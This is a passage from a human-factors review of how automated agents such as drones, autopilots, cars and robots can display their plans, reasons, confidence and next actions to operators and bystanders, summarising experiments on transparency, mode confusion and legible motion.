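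The reasons probably worked better here than in the vehicle-selection task because the errors were easier to check. If RoboLeader proposed a detour because of fog, the participant only had to look for fog in the commander's messages, whereas Tatasciore and colleagues' participants had to search several calculations for an omission.

Wright and colleagues had expected that too much information would overload people, but the third group did not report a heavier workload than the second. Ambiguity in the messages is a better explanation. Participants could not tell from the message whether a four-hour-old report of fog was still accurate, and some may have decided by trusting the agent. Scores on questions about what would happen to the convoy next tended to rise as the messages included more information, so the third group's problem was probably not a general loss of situation awareness.

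Asking users which version they trust is a risky way to choose a display. The second group made the fewest errors but trusted the agent least, while the third group trusted it most.

In the second experiment, participants also received information about the proposed detour. Giving reasons now had little effect on how often they wrongly accepted it. Adding the age of the information was again associated with poorer performance and quicker decisions. Individual differences mattered more than in the first experiment. Reasons may therefore be most useful when the operator cannot see the alternative directly, and designers should consider showing the alternative before adding more text about why the agent prefers it.

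### Whether to show the agent's confidence

Confidence information is the agent's estimate of how likely its advice is to be right, whereas a range of 14% to 34% for fuel on return describes a possible outcome of the plan. Tatasciore and colleagues tested confidence information and transparency in the same experiment. Their result differs from that of Vantrepotte and colleagues (2022) in *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions*.

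| | Vantrepotte and colleagues | Tatasciore and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Avoid an obstacle, with or without a free choice of direction | Accept a recommended vehicle or choose the other one |
| Confidence shown | The system's confidence in the direction to take | "Highly" (90%) or "somewhat" (60%) confident in the recommendation |
| Result of showing it | Better performance, stronger sense of agency, more confidence in the decision, more favourable view of the system | No overall effect on accuracy, decision time, workload, trust or usability |

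The confidence labels influenced participants in Tatasciore and colleagues' study. When the Recommender's confidence was labelled only "somewhat" confident, participants rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice. They took longer and found the work harder. The two labels appeared equally often, so their effects roughly cancelled out. Fuller reasons did not help participants use the labels better.

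The accuracy behind each label may be part of the explanation. Even "somewhat" confident advice was right more often than not, so the label alone gave participants no good reason to reject it. In 200 missions, split evenly between the two labels, "highly" confident advice would be right about 90 times and "somewhat" confident advice about 60 times. A participant who always agreed would make about 150 correct choices, while one who rejected only the "somewhat" confident recommendations would make about 130.

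Conditions were different in McGuirl and Sarter's (2006) experiment on aircraft icing, which Tatasciore and colleagues discuss. The system's advice was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% when it was low. Pilots who saw the system's confidence were less likely to accept wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Many always rejected low-confidence advice, which was sensible on average but meant rejecting it even when it was right.

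Another likely difference is how much time people have to check the advice. Suppose someone using the Recommender has time to examine only 100 of the 200 recommendations, always finds any error in those, and accepts the rest. Examining a random 100 would catch about 25 of the 50 errors, leaving 175 decisions correct. Examining the "somewhat" confident ones instead would catch 40, leaving 190 correct. With time to examine all 200, the labels would add nothing. Tatasciore and colleagues' participants had up to 25 seconds and no other task, so they were closer to the last case. The researchers note that graded alarms, which show a level of likelihood instead of just on or off, had helped people in experiments where they had other work to do.

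Vantrepotte and colleagues' participants may have had less information besides the system's confidence, which would make it more valuable. Avoiding an obstacle also seems closer to immediate response than to plan review, so the benefit may not carry over to a ten-minute decision. Only Vantrepotte and colleagues measured the sense of agency, but that cannot fully explain why the results differ, because performance improved too. The wording of the labels is a less likely cause, because Bartlett and McCarley, cited by Tatasciore and colleagues, found no benefit from a numerical rating, odds or a percentage in a simple visual task. To settle the question, researchers would need to vary both checking time and the accuracy behind each label within a single task.

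### Design choices for the flood search

For the review before launch, the evidence and the reasoning about formats lead to these choices.

| Design choice | Grounds |
|---|---|
| Put clock times on the map, mark the houses the route misses, and show the 20% limit beside the fuel range | The operator needs these to check the goal and constraints. This follows from the task, without a direct test |
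| Keep the whole plan visible and let the operator highlight the steps for one place or drone | Tintarev and Masthoff found no benefit from folding. Highlighting sped up answers about small plans, but wrong highlighting can mislead |
| Give each reason as a fact the operator can check, with the source beside it | Reasons sharply reduced wrong acceptances in Wright and colleagues' first experiment, where one message could expose the error |
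| Flag known conditions that the planner left out | Tatasciore and colleagues' participants rejected no more wrong advice when they had to notice omissions themselves. The flag is untested |
| Replace "report is four hours old" with what the age means, such as "water may have risen since; check the low bridge" | The age alone went with more wrong acceptances in the convoy task. The rewording is an inference |
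| Offer a second route, with the same measures in the same order | The operator can see the trade-off. Mercado and colleagues' agent offered two plans, but their experiment varied transparency, not the number of plans |
| Show confidence only if a low value would change what the operator checks or chooses | The benefit depends on how often low-confidence advice is wrong and how much time the operator has to check it |

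The operator also has to know which version of the plan they approved. If they change the search to start with the hamlet, the software should show the old and new fuel forecasts together before asking for approval. If the wind forecast changes and the software replans before launch, the earlier approval should lapse, and the display should mark what changed. Otherwise the drone may take off on a route nobody has reviewed while the screen still shows "approved".

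## Displays that help an operator anticipate the next action

Once the search drone is flying its approved route, the operator has to know its next action early enough to fit other work around it, and must also notice if that action is wrong. If the drone is about to turn north as planned, the operator might move a second drone out of its way or keep watching the third.

An operator needs less information to predict an agent's next action than to judge it. A message that a search drone will turn north in 30 seconds is enough to predict the turn. To see that the turn is a mistake, the operator also needs something to compare it with, such as the approved route drawn faintly behind the predicted one, or a mark on each house the drone has yet to search.

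### Mode confusion on the flight deck

Airline pilots have supervised automation in this way for decades. The flight guidance system of a modern airliner typically has more than 20 modes. Each mode sets a goal for the automation, such as holding an altitude or descending at a chosen rate. Pilots select some modes, but the system also switches modes without pilot input, for example when it levels the aircraft off at the altitude they set. Mode confusion occurs when a pilot is wrong about which mode is active or what it will make the aircraft do.

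In January 1995, *Aviation Week* listed 184 incidents and accidents that involved pilots' awareness of modes. One was the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992. Its pilots used the same knob to enter either an angle or a rate of descent, depending on the active mode. Entering 3.3 meant a descent of 3.3 degrees, or roughly 900 feet per minute at approach speed, while 33 meant 3,300 feet per minute. A mix-up between the two was among the explanations investigators took most seriously. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reported that, a few years later, the Air Transport Association of America, an airline trade group, called for carriers or their pilots to act in the near term to prevent common mode errors.

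Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens published an eye-tracking study in 2007 of what pilots look at while the automation flies. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the method. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines each flew a simulated Boeing 747-400 for about an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Air traffic control changed the runway, altered altitude restrictions and took the aircraft off its programmed path, so the pilots had to get the automation back into the right modes. Three times, the researchers artificially changed a mode label on the screen to see whether the pilot would notice. After the flight, they tested each pilot's understanding of the automation.

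The pilots looked at basic flight information far more than at the mode labels. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed changes the system made by itself. Sometimes they looked at a new label but didn't work out what it meant for the aircraft's behaviour. The researchers attributed these failures partly to the pilots' incomplete knowledge of complex modes and partly to the cockpit showing so little of what the automation was doing.

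Eye tracking is limited evidence of what a pilot is aware of. Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that a person can look at an indication without becoming aware of it, and can know something without having looked at its indication. A pilot who never glanced at the label might still have known that the aircraft was levelling off. Findings that combine eye movements with what pilots did and understood are therefore stronger.

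According to guidance from the Flight Safety Foundation, pilots should always know what they told the aircraft to do, whether it is doing that, and what they planned for it to do next. During mode confusion, pilots may know their own plan perfectly and still be surprised, because the aircraft is going to do something else. A display that helps them anticipate the next action has to show both what they planned and what the aircraft is going to do.

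### What each format can predict

In this table, look-ahead means how far into the future a display extends. The entries are based on what each format represents, because the experiments described below seldom compare formats.

| Format | Lead time it gives | When it becomes misleading | How to show uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode label | None for an active mode. A label for a mode that is waiting to start gives notice, but no time | Immediately, if the same label covers different behaviours | Name the condition that will trigger the change |
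| Next-action message | Usually seconds, and up to a minute or so for a slow vehicle | When the agent is likely to select another action before this one starts | Add the condition, such as "north if the sweep finds nobody" |
| Trend line, which extends the present motion | Seconds | As soon as a turn or change of speed could produce an error that matters | End the line at that point |
| Predicted path, which uses the agent's plan | Seconds to minutes | When drift or replanning could produce an error that matters | A widening band for drift, and separate branches for alternatives |
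| Countdown | Exact, if the start time is fixed | When the possible start times are far apart compared with the time left | A range, or the event that must come first |
| Indicator of approaching limits | As far ahead as the system can predict the limiting condition | When the agent can stop for reasons the indicator doesn't measure | A zone near the limit, not a sharp line |

### Mode labels and next-action messages

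Aircraft displays usually distinguish an active mode from an armed one, which will take over when some condition is met. In Garmin's *Flight Director Modes*, armed modes appear in white and active modes in green. When an armed mode takes over automatically, its label moves to the active position and shows in inverse green and black for ten seconds.

An "armed" label is a limited display of intent that shows which mode may engage next. On Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which strayed far off course in 1983 before a Soviet fighter shot it down, the inertial navigation display looked the same whether the inertial navigation mode was armed or engaged. The pilots could not tell from it whether the aircraft was following the programmed route or had yet to start.

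The ten-second highlight appears only after the change has happened, and a pilot who looks up fifteen seconds later sees an ordinary green label. The search drone's label has the same weakness when it changes from SEARCH to TRANSIT. The operator learns that the drone has stopped searching but has to remember where it goes next.

A next-action message removes some of that mental work by naming the action. In *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, Le Goff, Rey and colleagues (2018) tested such messages in two experiments with an aircraft supervision task. Participants saw the word and arrow described earlier before the system avoided a conflict. The messages improved both performance and acceptance. Pagliari and colleagues argue that such a message lets people form a prediction and compare it with what happens, which an operator must also do to notice that something is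 wrong.

The performance result makes this better evidence than a feeling of control alone. A team that adopts the format should still test it with some wrong manoeuvres to see whether people object or just accept everything more readily.

The word "AVOID" and an arrow suit a manoeuvre that starts almost at once. When the manoeuvre is half a minute away, the drone's message could be "Next: north at the mill, about 30 s". Naming the place lets the operator find it on the map and see whether the second drone is there. If the drone then selects a different action, the old message has to disappear or visibly change, because a stale message is worse than none if the operator is about to move another aircraft relying on it.

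### Trend lines and predicted paths

A trend line projects the present motion forward. On many airliners, a line beside the speed scale shows what the airspeed will be in ten seconds if the aircraft keeps accelerating or slowing at its current rate. The calculation doesn't use the automation's plans, so the line remains available when those plans are unclear. For the same reason, a trend line cannot show a planned turn before it begins.

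The error grows quickly. If a drone starts to accelerate in a direction the line does not predict, the distance between the predicted and actual positions is about half the acceleration multiplied by the square of the time. Rearranging gives the longest useful line:

**look-ahead limit = √(2 × largest acceptable error ÷ unpredicted acceleration)**

Suppose the drone flies at 15 metres per second and can turn at 3 degrees per second, which is a sideways acceleration of about 0.79 m/s². If the operator can tolerate an error of 50 metres, a straight line showing the drone's predicted path can extend about 11 seconds ahead at most. At 30 seconds, the line could be wrong by about 330 metres. An operator using it to keep two drones apart would be safer with a short line than a long one.

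A predicted path can include the turns the software is already set to make. *Increasing Pilots Understanding of Future Automation State* describes a simulator study of one such display at NASA's Langley Research Center. The system computes an aircraft's horizontal and vertical path for the next five minutes from the automation's present and intended states. It addresses a problem with mode labels, which require pilots to combine several pieces of information to work out whether a change is coming and exactly when.

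*Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* (Mumaw, 2021) proposes a more modest addition, an "interpreter" display that would show in simple graphics what the automatic flight system is doing and what it will do next. It is a "Plan B" because manufacturers have commercial reasons not to redesign the main cockpit displays. A redesign can add certification risk and training costs, and the aircraft may lose its common type rating, which lets pilots qualified on one variant fly another. An extra screen could go into existing aircraft. The paper covers the design principles and only initial evaluation work, so the case for the display still rests mostly on the known failures of the labels.

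Even a path drawn from the agent's own plan goes wrong eventually, in two different ways. One is drift. If an unexpected wind changes the drone's ground speed by 1 metre per second, the drone will be 60 metres from its predicted position after one minute and 300 metres after five. The other is replanning, which can make the path wrong all at once. If the software changes its route at random times, on average once every ten minutes, the chance that the displayed path is still the intended one after *t* minutes is

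**e^(−t/10)**

In this invented example, the chance that the agent is still following the displayed path is about 90% after one minute but only 61% after five. A team can get the real rate of replanning from the agent's logs and use it to decide how far ahead to draw the path.

The two kinds of error need different drawings. A gradually widening band represents drift fairly well, but it does not work for a choice between alternatives. If the drone may pass a hill on either the left or the right, a single band centred on the average of the two paths would run into the hill. Two thin branches would show the operator that the software has not chosen a side and which areas to keep clear.

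### Countdowns

A countdown shows when an action will start, but another format is needed to show what the action is. Its precision is useful when the start time is fixed, as when a drone flying at a steady speed will turn at a certain point. The precision is misleading when the drone will turn only after finishing a camera sweep that could take anywhere from 20 to 40 seconds. A countdown from 30 would then reach zero too early, or stop and jump. A label such as "After this sweep, 20–40 s" is less tidy but more accurate.

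Designers also have to decide which event a countdown should end at. Operators may read a countdown to a drone's turn as the time they have left to respond. But if the turn begins in 30 seconds and a second drone needs 12 seconds to get out of the way, they have only 18 seconds to send the command. The display can instead count down to that deadline, with a label such as "Move drone B within 18 s". The drawback is that this countdown depends on where drone B is, and is only as accurate as the software's estimate of how fast B can move.

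### Indicators of approaching limits

Sometimes the next thing an agent does is stop coping. Partial driving automation, for instance, can steer and control speed while the driver supervises, but the steering part may give up in a sharp bend. A driver who sees the limit approaching can be ready before the car asks for help, and might slow down so that it never has to. (A signal that the driver must take over now is a matter for displays for an immediate response.)

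Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, developed an indicator based on information that the car already has. It projects the sideways acceleration in the next bend from the bend's radius and the current speed:

**sideways acceleration = speed² ÷ radius**

Suppose, with invented figures, that the steering works up to a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² and the next bend has a radius of 150 metres. At 80 km/h the car would need about 3.3 m/s², so the steering would stop working. At 75 km/h it would need 2.9, which is within the limit. But if the map gives a radius 10% larger than the real one, the true figure at 75 km/h is 3.2 and the steering would stop working. A sharp boundary between green and red would hide this uncertainty, so the indicator should show a zone of doubt near the limit. The lead time depends on the distance to the bend,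 and is nine seconds for a bend 200 metres ahead at 80 km/h.

The experiment compared an ordinary visual interface with one that combined the limit indicator, sounds and feedback through the steering wheel. Forty drivers aged 39 to 65 used a simulator over three weeks. They met bends, worn road markings, traffic jams and fog, any of which could cause the automation to suspend itself.

The fuller interface helped drivers direct their attention appropriately and increased their trust and their awareness of the active mode, though the effects depended on the situation. Drivers also learned more about what the automation could not handle, but this did not necessarily make them drive better when they had to take over.

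The experiment presented the sounds, steering-wheel feedback and indicator together, so it cannot show how much the indicator contributed. It is less surprising that the results depended on the situation, because a map can warn of a bend but will not usually show where fog has gathered or road markings have worn away. One indicator may therefore give good warning of some limits and hardly any of others.

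Two of the measures are also doubtful signs of a good interface. Monsaingeon and colleagues expected a good interface to make drivers look at the instrument cluster more before a suspension, but drivers can't watch the bend while they are looking at the cluster. They also predicted higher trust, although their stated aim was appropriate trust. A driver who has just learned that the car cannot steer through sharp bends should arguably trust it less there.

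The indicator could also specify which function may stop. When lane-centring reaches its limit in a bend, cruise control keeps regulating the speed, so the driver has to take over only the steering. "Steering may stop in this bend" prepares them for that, whereas "Automation near limit" does not identify the function.

### The Autonomous Squad Member

The most direct evidence on whether projections help people predict an agent's next action comes from the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad. It selects actions such as moving forward, going round an obstacle or seeking cover, and predicts how they will affect its resources. Researchers used it to test displays built on the SAT model.

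In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 students in three groups watched a robot's icon travel along a route and answered questions when it stopped.

| Group | Information on the display |
|---|---|
| 1 | Coloured icons for the current state of the robot's perception, battery, mechanics and communications |
| 2 | The same, with zones on the map that could help or hinder it, such as smooth ground or radio jamming |
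| 3 | The same as group 2, with the expected state of its resources at the end of the route, and opacity to show whether information about a zone was certain |

Group 3 did no better than group 2. Their overall results on the awareness questions did not differ reliably. When participants had to explain why the robot's resources had fallen, for example, group 2 scored 86% and group 3 scored 79%. Group 1 scored 31% on that question, but its display did not show the zones that explained the losses, so comparing it with the other two groups is hardly fair.

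The questions are a likely reason for the lack of difference. Participants had to report things such as which resources were green, when the status had last changed, and what hazard the robot had last crossed. None of the eight questions was directly about what the robot would do next or what state it would be in later, so projected information would have had little chance to help.

A second experiment, reported in *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction With An Autonomous Robotic Agent* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2015), also found no gain in situation awareness, although the additional information helped people adjust their trust in the robot without excessive workload. *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017) reports a different result from a larger experiment with 60 participants.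 Each participant used four versions of the display while also looking for threats in a virtual environment. The first version showed the robot's current status and goal. The second added its main reason for acting, the third added predictions, including its resource use and arrival time, and the fourth added uncertainty, drawn as auras around icons.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of this research, reports that people predicted the robot's future state better with the third display than with the first or second. The third display added only predictions to the second, yet people also understood the robot's reasoning better with it. The fourth display gave no further benefit. Trust was highest with the third display, and workload did not differ between displays.

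These gains were modest, accounting for about 6–7% of the variation in awareness scores. A comparison within the same person can detect a difference of that size more easily than a comparison between groups of 15, which may be another reason the first experiment missed it. Someone who sees a projected arrival time can also answer a question about arrival by reading the screen. That is a good use of a display, but a correct answer doesn't show that the person would notice a wrong detour.

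The fourth display also leaves open whether uncertainty is worth showing. The auras showed uncertainty in the robot's information about its surroundings, so a participant could learn that a hazard might not be there but would still have had to work out what this meant for the robot's next move. Showing uncertainty about the path itself, where the operator is already looking for it, might be more useful, but this is a conjecture.

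Most research of this kind has used robots that make no mistakes, according to the U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning*. In the study it describes, researchers examined whether people who saw a robot make a mistake then considered it less reliable, even when they could see its reasoning. The title suggests that showing a robot's reasoning may do little to offset an error people have seen.

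### Planned manoeuvres at sea

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, asked 34 professional ship navigators to interpret the display of an automated system that avoids collisions and groundings. The study used 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and four versions of the display, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

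The display grew out of a goal-directed task analysis, the kind of analysis that should precede any intent display. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, describes observing and interviewing 11 navigators for the analysis, then holding design workshops with five.

Displaying more information improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their mental workload. With the added information, complex traffic also no longer affected how well they understood the system's reasoning. However, navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display included its reasoning. Complex traffic slowed them down regardless of which display they used.

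Whether the delay matters depends on how long the operator has to decide. A navigator with five minutes before a course change can spare a few seconds to learn which ship the system is avoiding. Van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to be careful about applying the same principle where time is critical. A display could keep most of the benefit by always showing the planned track and giving the reasons only on request. That arrangement would need its own test, because people may not ask for reasons when they most need them.

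In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) tested several layers of information with nautical students and licensed navigators. Participants preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen next. But the layers did not improve every level of awareness, and the researchers saw a tendency toward passive decision-making.

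Passivity is a particular danger when an operator is anticipating the agent's next action, because doing nothing is usually correct. To an observer, a navigator who has stopped thinking about the planned turn looks the same as one who has checked and approved it. A clear predicted track might encourage navigators to stop thinking, since it shows them the predicted path before they have formed an expectation to compare it with. This is another reason to keep the approved route or the relevant limit on the screen, so that the navigator can see any departure from it.

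### When to announce a car's manoeuvre

A driver may have only a few seconds between learning about a manoeuvre and feeling it. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo and colleagues (2015) used a driving simulator with automatic braking to compare spoken messages played just before the car acted. Participants drove poorly when the message gave only the action ("The car is braking"). They drove better when it gave only the cause ("Obstacle ahead"), and they preferred this message. Messages that gave both led to the safest driving but also to more negative feelings.

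Stating the cause probably helped because it directed attention to the road, where drivers could see the obstacle. They would soon feel the braking anyway, but they cannot feel a lane change until it starts, so naming the action may matter more there. The result therefore does not justify leaving the action out of every message.

In *Look who's talking now*, Du and colleagues (2019) varied when an automated car explained its actions. Thirty-two people rode in a simulated car that gave no explanation, explained its action beforehand, explained it afterwards, or explained it and let them approve or reject it. Explanations before the action were associated with higher trust in the car and a stronger preference for it. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ. The experiment supports explaining a manoeuvre beforehand, but trust and preference do not show whether people predicted the manoeuvre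 correctly or would have noticed a bad one.

Neither experiment establishes how many seconds of notice are best. The driver needs at least enough time to respond, which for a lane change includes checking the mirror. Earlier notice allows for slower drivers but makes it more likely that the car will abandon the manoeuvre after announcing it. Suppose a gap in traffic closes at random, after 20 seconds on average. A lane change announced 3 seconds ahead would fail to happen about 14% of the time, and one announced 10 seconds ahead about 39%. Drivers who hear that many false announcements may stop checking them. The car could give both early and late notice by showing a subtle cue first, such as a faint arrow toward the next lane, and then a stronger signal when it is about to move.

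Carmakers must also meet the legal minimums in UN Regulation 171, which covers driver control assistance systems. These systems help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. Regulators have amended the regulation since adopting it in 2024, so the design team should check the version that applies to the car's type approval for the signals required when the car initiates a manoeuvre. Including those signals does not show that drivers can use the notice they give.

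## Signals for people who share a space with a robot or vehicle

Someone who meets a delivery robot in a hospital corridor may never have seen one before, whereas drivers can learn a car's signals over several weeks and drone operators can train on the console. The person in the corridor has no screen showing the robot's route and no button to stop it, and may be reading a message on their phone. They can control only their own movement, so a signal is useful only if it helps them decide whether to keep walking, step aside or wait.

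Most of what an operator needs is useless to bystanders. The person on the roof in the flooded valley doesn't need the drone's fuel forecast, but does need to know when and where the life jacket will land. They have never seen the approved route, so they cannot compare the drone's behaviour with it. A bystander will probably act on a wrong signal that an operator might catch.

A warehouse worker who passes the same robots every day can learn that an amber light means a left turn, and the employer can hand out vibrating wristbands. A visitor has neither the experience nor the wristband, so a signal that works for staff may fail for visitors.

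### What robots signal, where and to whom

*How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues, 2023) reviews 77 papers on robots, excluding automated cars, that signal their movements to people. Many of the papers cover several signals, for a total of 172, which are sorted here by the role of the person receiving them.

| Role | Relationship to the robot | Papers | Signals |
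|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Supervises the robot and can intervene | 47 | 94 |
| Collaborator | Works with the robot on the same task | 18 | 37 |
| Bystander | Has unrelated business in the same space | 17 | 23 |
| Co-worker | Does a separate task beside the robot | 6 | 18 |

Only 41 of the 172 signals were for co-workers or bystanders. More than half were for observers, whose job is to watch the robot. Only two papers were set outdoors, and nearly all the papers paired one person with one robot, so the findings may not apply to a crowded pavement.

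Slightly more than half of the signals (93) indicate how the robot will move, such as the path it will take or the object it will pick up. Another 39 show the robot's state, from which a person may work out what it will do, and 27 are requests for the person to do something, such as open a door. Only 13 are meant to get the person's attention. Pascher and colleagues argue that co-workers and bystanders often need an attention signal before they can understand any other, but they found little evidence on when a robot has to give one.

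The robot gives 114 of the signals, through its movements or through lights, screens and projectors attached to it. Another 50 use equipment that people wear or hold, and only 8 come from the surroundings, such as a screen on a storage bin. Few bystanders will be wearing a headset, so signals that need worn or held equipment are mostly useful to staff.

The review also separates signals that appear at the place they refer to, such as an arrow on the floor, from those that don't, such as a beep. Someone who hears a beep still has to work out which robot made it and where that robot is going. Combining a voice or a symbol with a pointing gesture or a light at the target can make this easier.

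### Motion that reveals the goal

Every moving robot signals through its motion. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion, which designers often treat as the same thing. Predictable motion matches what an observer expects when they know the robot's goal. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

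When a robot arm reaches for one of two bottles standing close together, people expect it to move in a straight line, but for most of that path it could be heading for either bottle. If the arm first swings out to the right, people can tell sooner that it is reaching for the right-hand bottle, although they would not have expected that path.

The mathematics assumes that people expect a robot to be efficient. An observer considers each possible goal and asks how wasteful the movement so far would be if that were the goal. The less wasteful it would be, the more likely the goal. If waste means extra distance, and all the goals are equally likely at the start, then

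**weight of a goal = e^(−extra distance)**

The extra distance for a goal is the distance travelled so far, plus the shortest remaining distance to that goal, minus the shortest distance from the start to that goal. A goal's probability is its weight divided by the total weight of all goals.

For example, a robot crosses a hall towards two doors 10 metres ahead, one 2 metres to the left of straight ahead and the other 2 metres to the right. It is going to the right-hand door. With distances measured in metres, the model gives that door a 68% probability when the robot is halfway along a straight path. If the robot swings out and is 2 metres further to the right at the halfway point, the probability is 88%. The swing adds about 70 centimetres to a 10.2-metre trip.

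Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score is the average of this probability over the whole movement, with early moments counting for more. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) defines legibility with the same kind of average.

To test the idea, Dragan and Srinivasa showed 432 people online videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects. Some viewers had to stop the video as soon as they knew the target. On a score that rewarded early correct answers, they averaged 6.75 for legible movements and 5.73 for predictable ones, compared with 2.5 for random guessing.

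Other viewers rated how well each movement matched their expectations. They expected a direct reach from the dot and the human, but not from HERB. The researchers asked five more people how HERB would move and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another thought it would move one joint at a time. The formula depends on knowing what people consider efficient, and they may not agree when the robot is unfamiliar.

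Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found that exaggerating a robot's motion beyond a certain point confused observers and made them less confident about its goal. They therefore limit how far the robot may depart from the efficient path. In another of their examples, swinging away from the wrong goal took the robot closer to an obstacle than people would expect. If the obstacle could be a person, the planner needs a fixed safety distance that applies even when moving closer would make the robot's goal clearer.

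### Passing someone in a corridor

Someone walking towards a robot can't pause it the way a viewer can pause a video. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) tested legible motion with people who had to get past the robot. Forty-five participants walked back and forth along a corridor 2 metres wide, putting stickers on a pad at each end, while a robot came the other way. Each participant met five versions of the robot. One was designed to make its destination clear, three were designed to make clear on which side they would pass, and one only avoided collisions.

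The researchers calculated how close the person and the robot would come if both kept their current speed and direction. The second column below shows the time between this predicted gap settling above 0.8 metres and the two passing each other. A longer time means they resolved the encounter earlier.

| What the robot signalled | Time in hand when the encounter was settled | Robot's share of the avoiding | Competence rating, 1 to 9 |
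|---|---|---|---|
| The passing side already emerging from both their movements | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 |
| The side the person seemed less likely to take | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 |
| A fixed side, chosen at random | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 |
| Nothing beyond avoiding a collision | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 |
| Its destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 |

Signalling the destination was no better than signalling nothing. Participants could already tell that a robot coming towards them in a corridor was going to the other end, so they learned nothing new from the signal. They needed to know which side to take. At their average walking speed, the best version gave them a clear path when the robot was still more than 2 metres away, while the destination version did so only when they were almost level with it.

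The two versions that adapted to the person also made room for them, so part of their advantage may come from courtesy rather than clearer signalling. The version that chose a side at random is a better test of signalling alone. It settled encounters almost a second earlier than the version that signalled nothing, and people walked more smoothly, but they rated the two as equally competent. Some complained that the robot "didn't adapt to my walking style". Clear signalling alone seems to have changed how people moved, but they thought better of the robot only when it also adapted to them.

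Participants also rated the statement "I was quickly and accurately able to tell where the robot wants to go", and their ratings did not differ reliably between the five designs. They may have taken "where" to mean the end of the corridor, which was always clear. A team relying on this question alone would have concluded that the designs were equally good.

In a second study, another 45 people did the same task with three of the versions while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. Their opinions of the versions no longer differed, but the signalling versions still settled encounters 1 to 1.5 seconds earlier. Goyal and colleagues had expected signalling to help distracted people more than attentive ones, but found no evidence that it did.

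The participants were distracted, but they had practised the task and knew that a robot would come towards them after each gong. The robot moved at only 0.33 metres per second. They were mostly in their early twenties and fairly familiar with robotics. The results therefore don't show what happens when someone comes out of a doorway without knowing that a robot is there.

### Paths in augmented reality and on the floor

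Movement can show which side a robot will take, but not where it will be in 20 seconds. Augmented reality (AR), which adds computer images to a person's view, can show the robot's whole route. Walker, Hedayati and colleagues tested this in 2018 with a flying robot and a headset. VRROOM's *AR Makes Robots Better Co-Workers* describes three of their designs.

- NavPoints drew the route as lines between spheres. A shadow beneath each sphere marked its place on the floor, and two timers above it showed when the robot would arrive and leave.
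- Arrow sent a virtual arrowhead ahead of the robot along its future path, with a line trailing behind it.
- Gaze covered the robot with a large virtual eye that looked at its destination and then, as it got close, at the next one.

A fourth design, a small radar in the corner of the view, showed the robot's status (its position relative to the wearer) rather than its intent.

*Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality* (Wei, 2019) summarises an experiment on four designs for showing a robot's intended motion. Sixty people took part, 12 with each design and 12 with no added images. They had eight minutes to make as many strings of beads as they could at workstations they shared with the robot. Whenever it came to theirs, they had to move at least 2 metres away until it left. People were significantly more efficient with NavPoints, Arrow or Gaze than with no images, but not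 with the radar. NavPoints made the robot's intentions clearest.

This result fits the task, because someone who knows that the robot will arrive in 15 seconds and stay for 10 can finish a string first or start another elsewhere. Only NavPoints gave those times. Gaze showed the robot's direction well enough, but one participant said that giant floating eyeballs "bring killer robots to mind".

The team also tried two other designs but dropped them after pilot tests. Virtual walls around the robot's path cluttered the view as they appeared and vanished. A path drawn on the floor showed where the robot was going but not how high it would be. The floor path could still suit a robot on wheels, since it stays on the ground.

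People in the comparison group also wore the headset, so the experiment shows that the images helped people who were already wearing it, but not that a factory would gain by issuing headsets, which participants found uncomfortable. In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, by Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 32 people judged whether a robot arm's planned movement would hit anything. They were 16% more accurate and took 62% less time with the headset than with the next best display. However, they were judging a plan, and they gave it their full attention.

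A robot with a projector can show its path to everyone nearby, and they don't need headsets to see it. Pascher and colleagues describe two experiments with mobile robots. In one, by Chadalavada and colleagues, projected paths let people choose safer routes around the robot. In the other, Hetherington and colleagues found that people understood a projected arrow better than flashing lights and considered it more socially acceptable.

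The length of a projected path limits how much notice it can give. A robot that moves at 1.5 metres per second and projects its next 3 metres of travel gives two seconds' notice to someone about to step in front of it. A longer projection gives more notice, but the path is more likely to change, and sunlight or other people's feet may hide the projection.

### Lights, sounds and vibration

A light or a sound is cheaper than a projector and can attract the attention of someone looking elsewhere, but it carries less information. Visitors can read a pair of flashing lights on a robot as they would a car's indicators, but they will have to guess what a strip that turns purple means.

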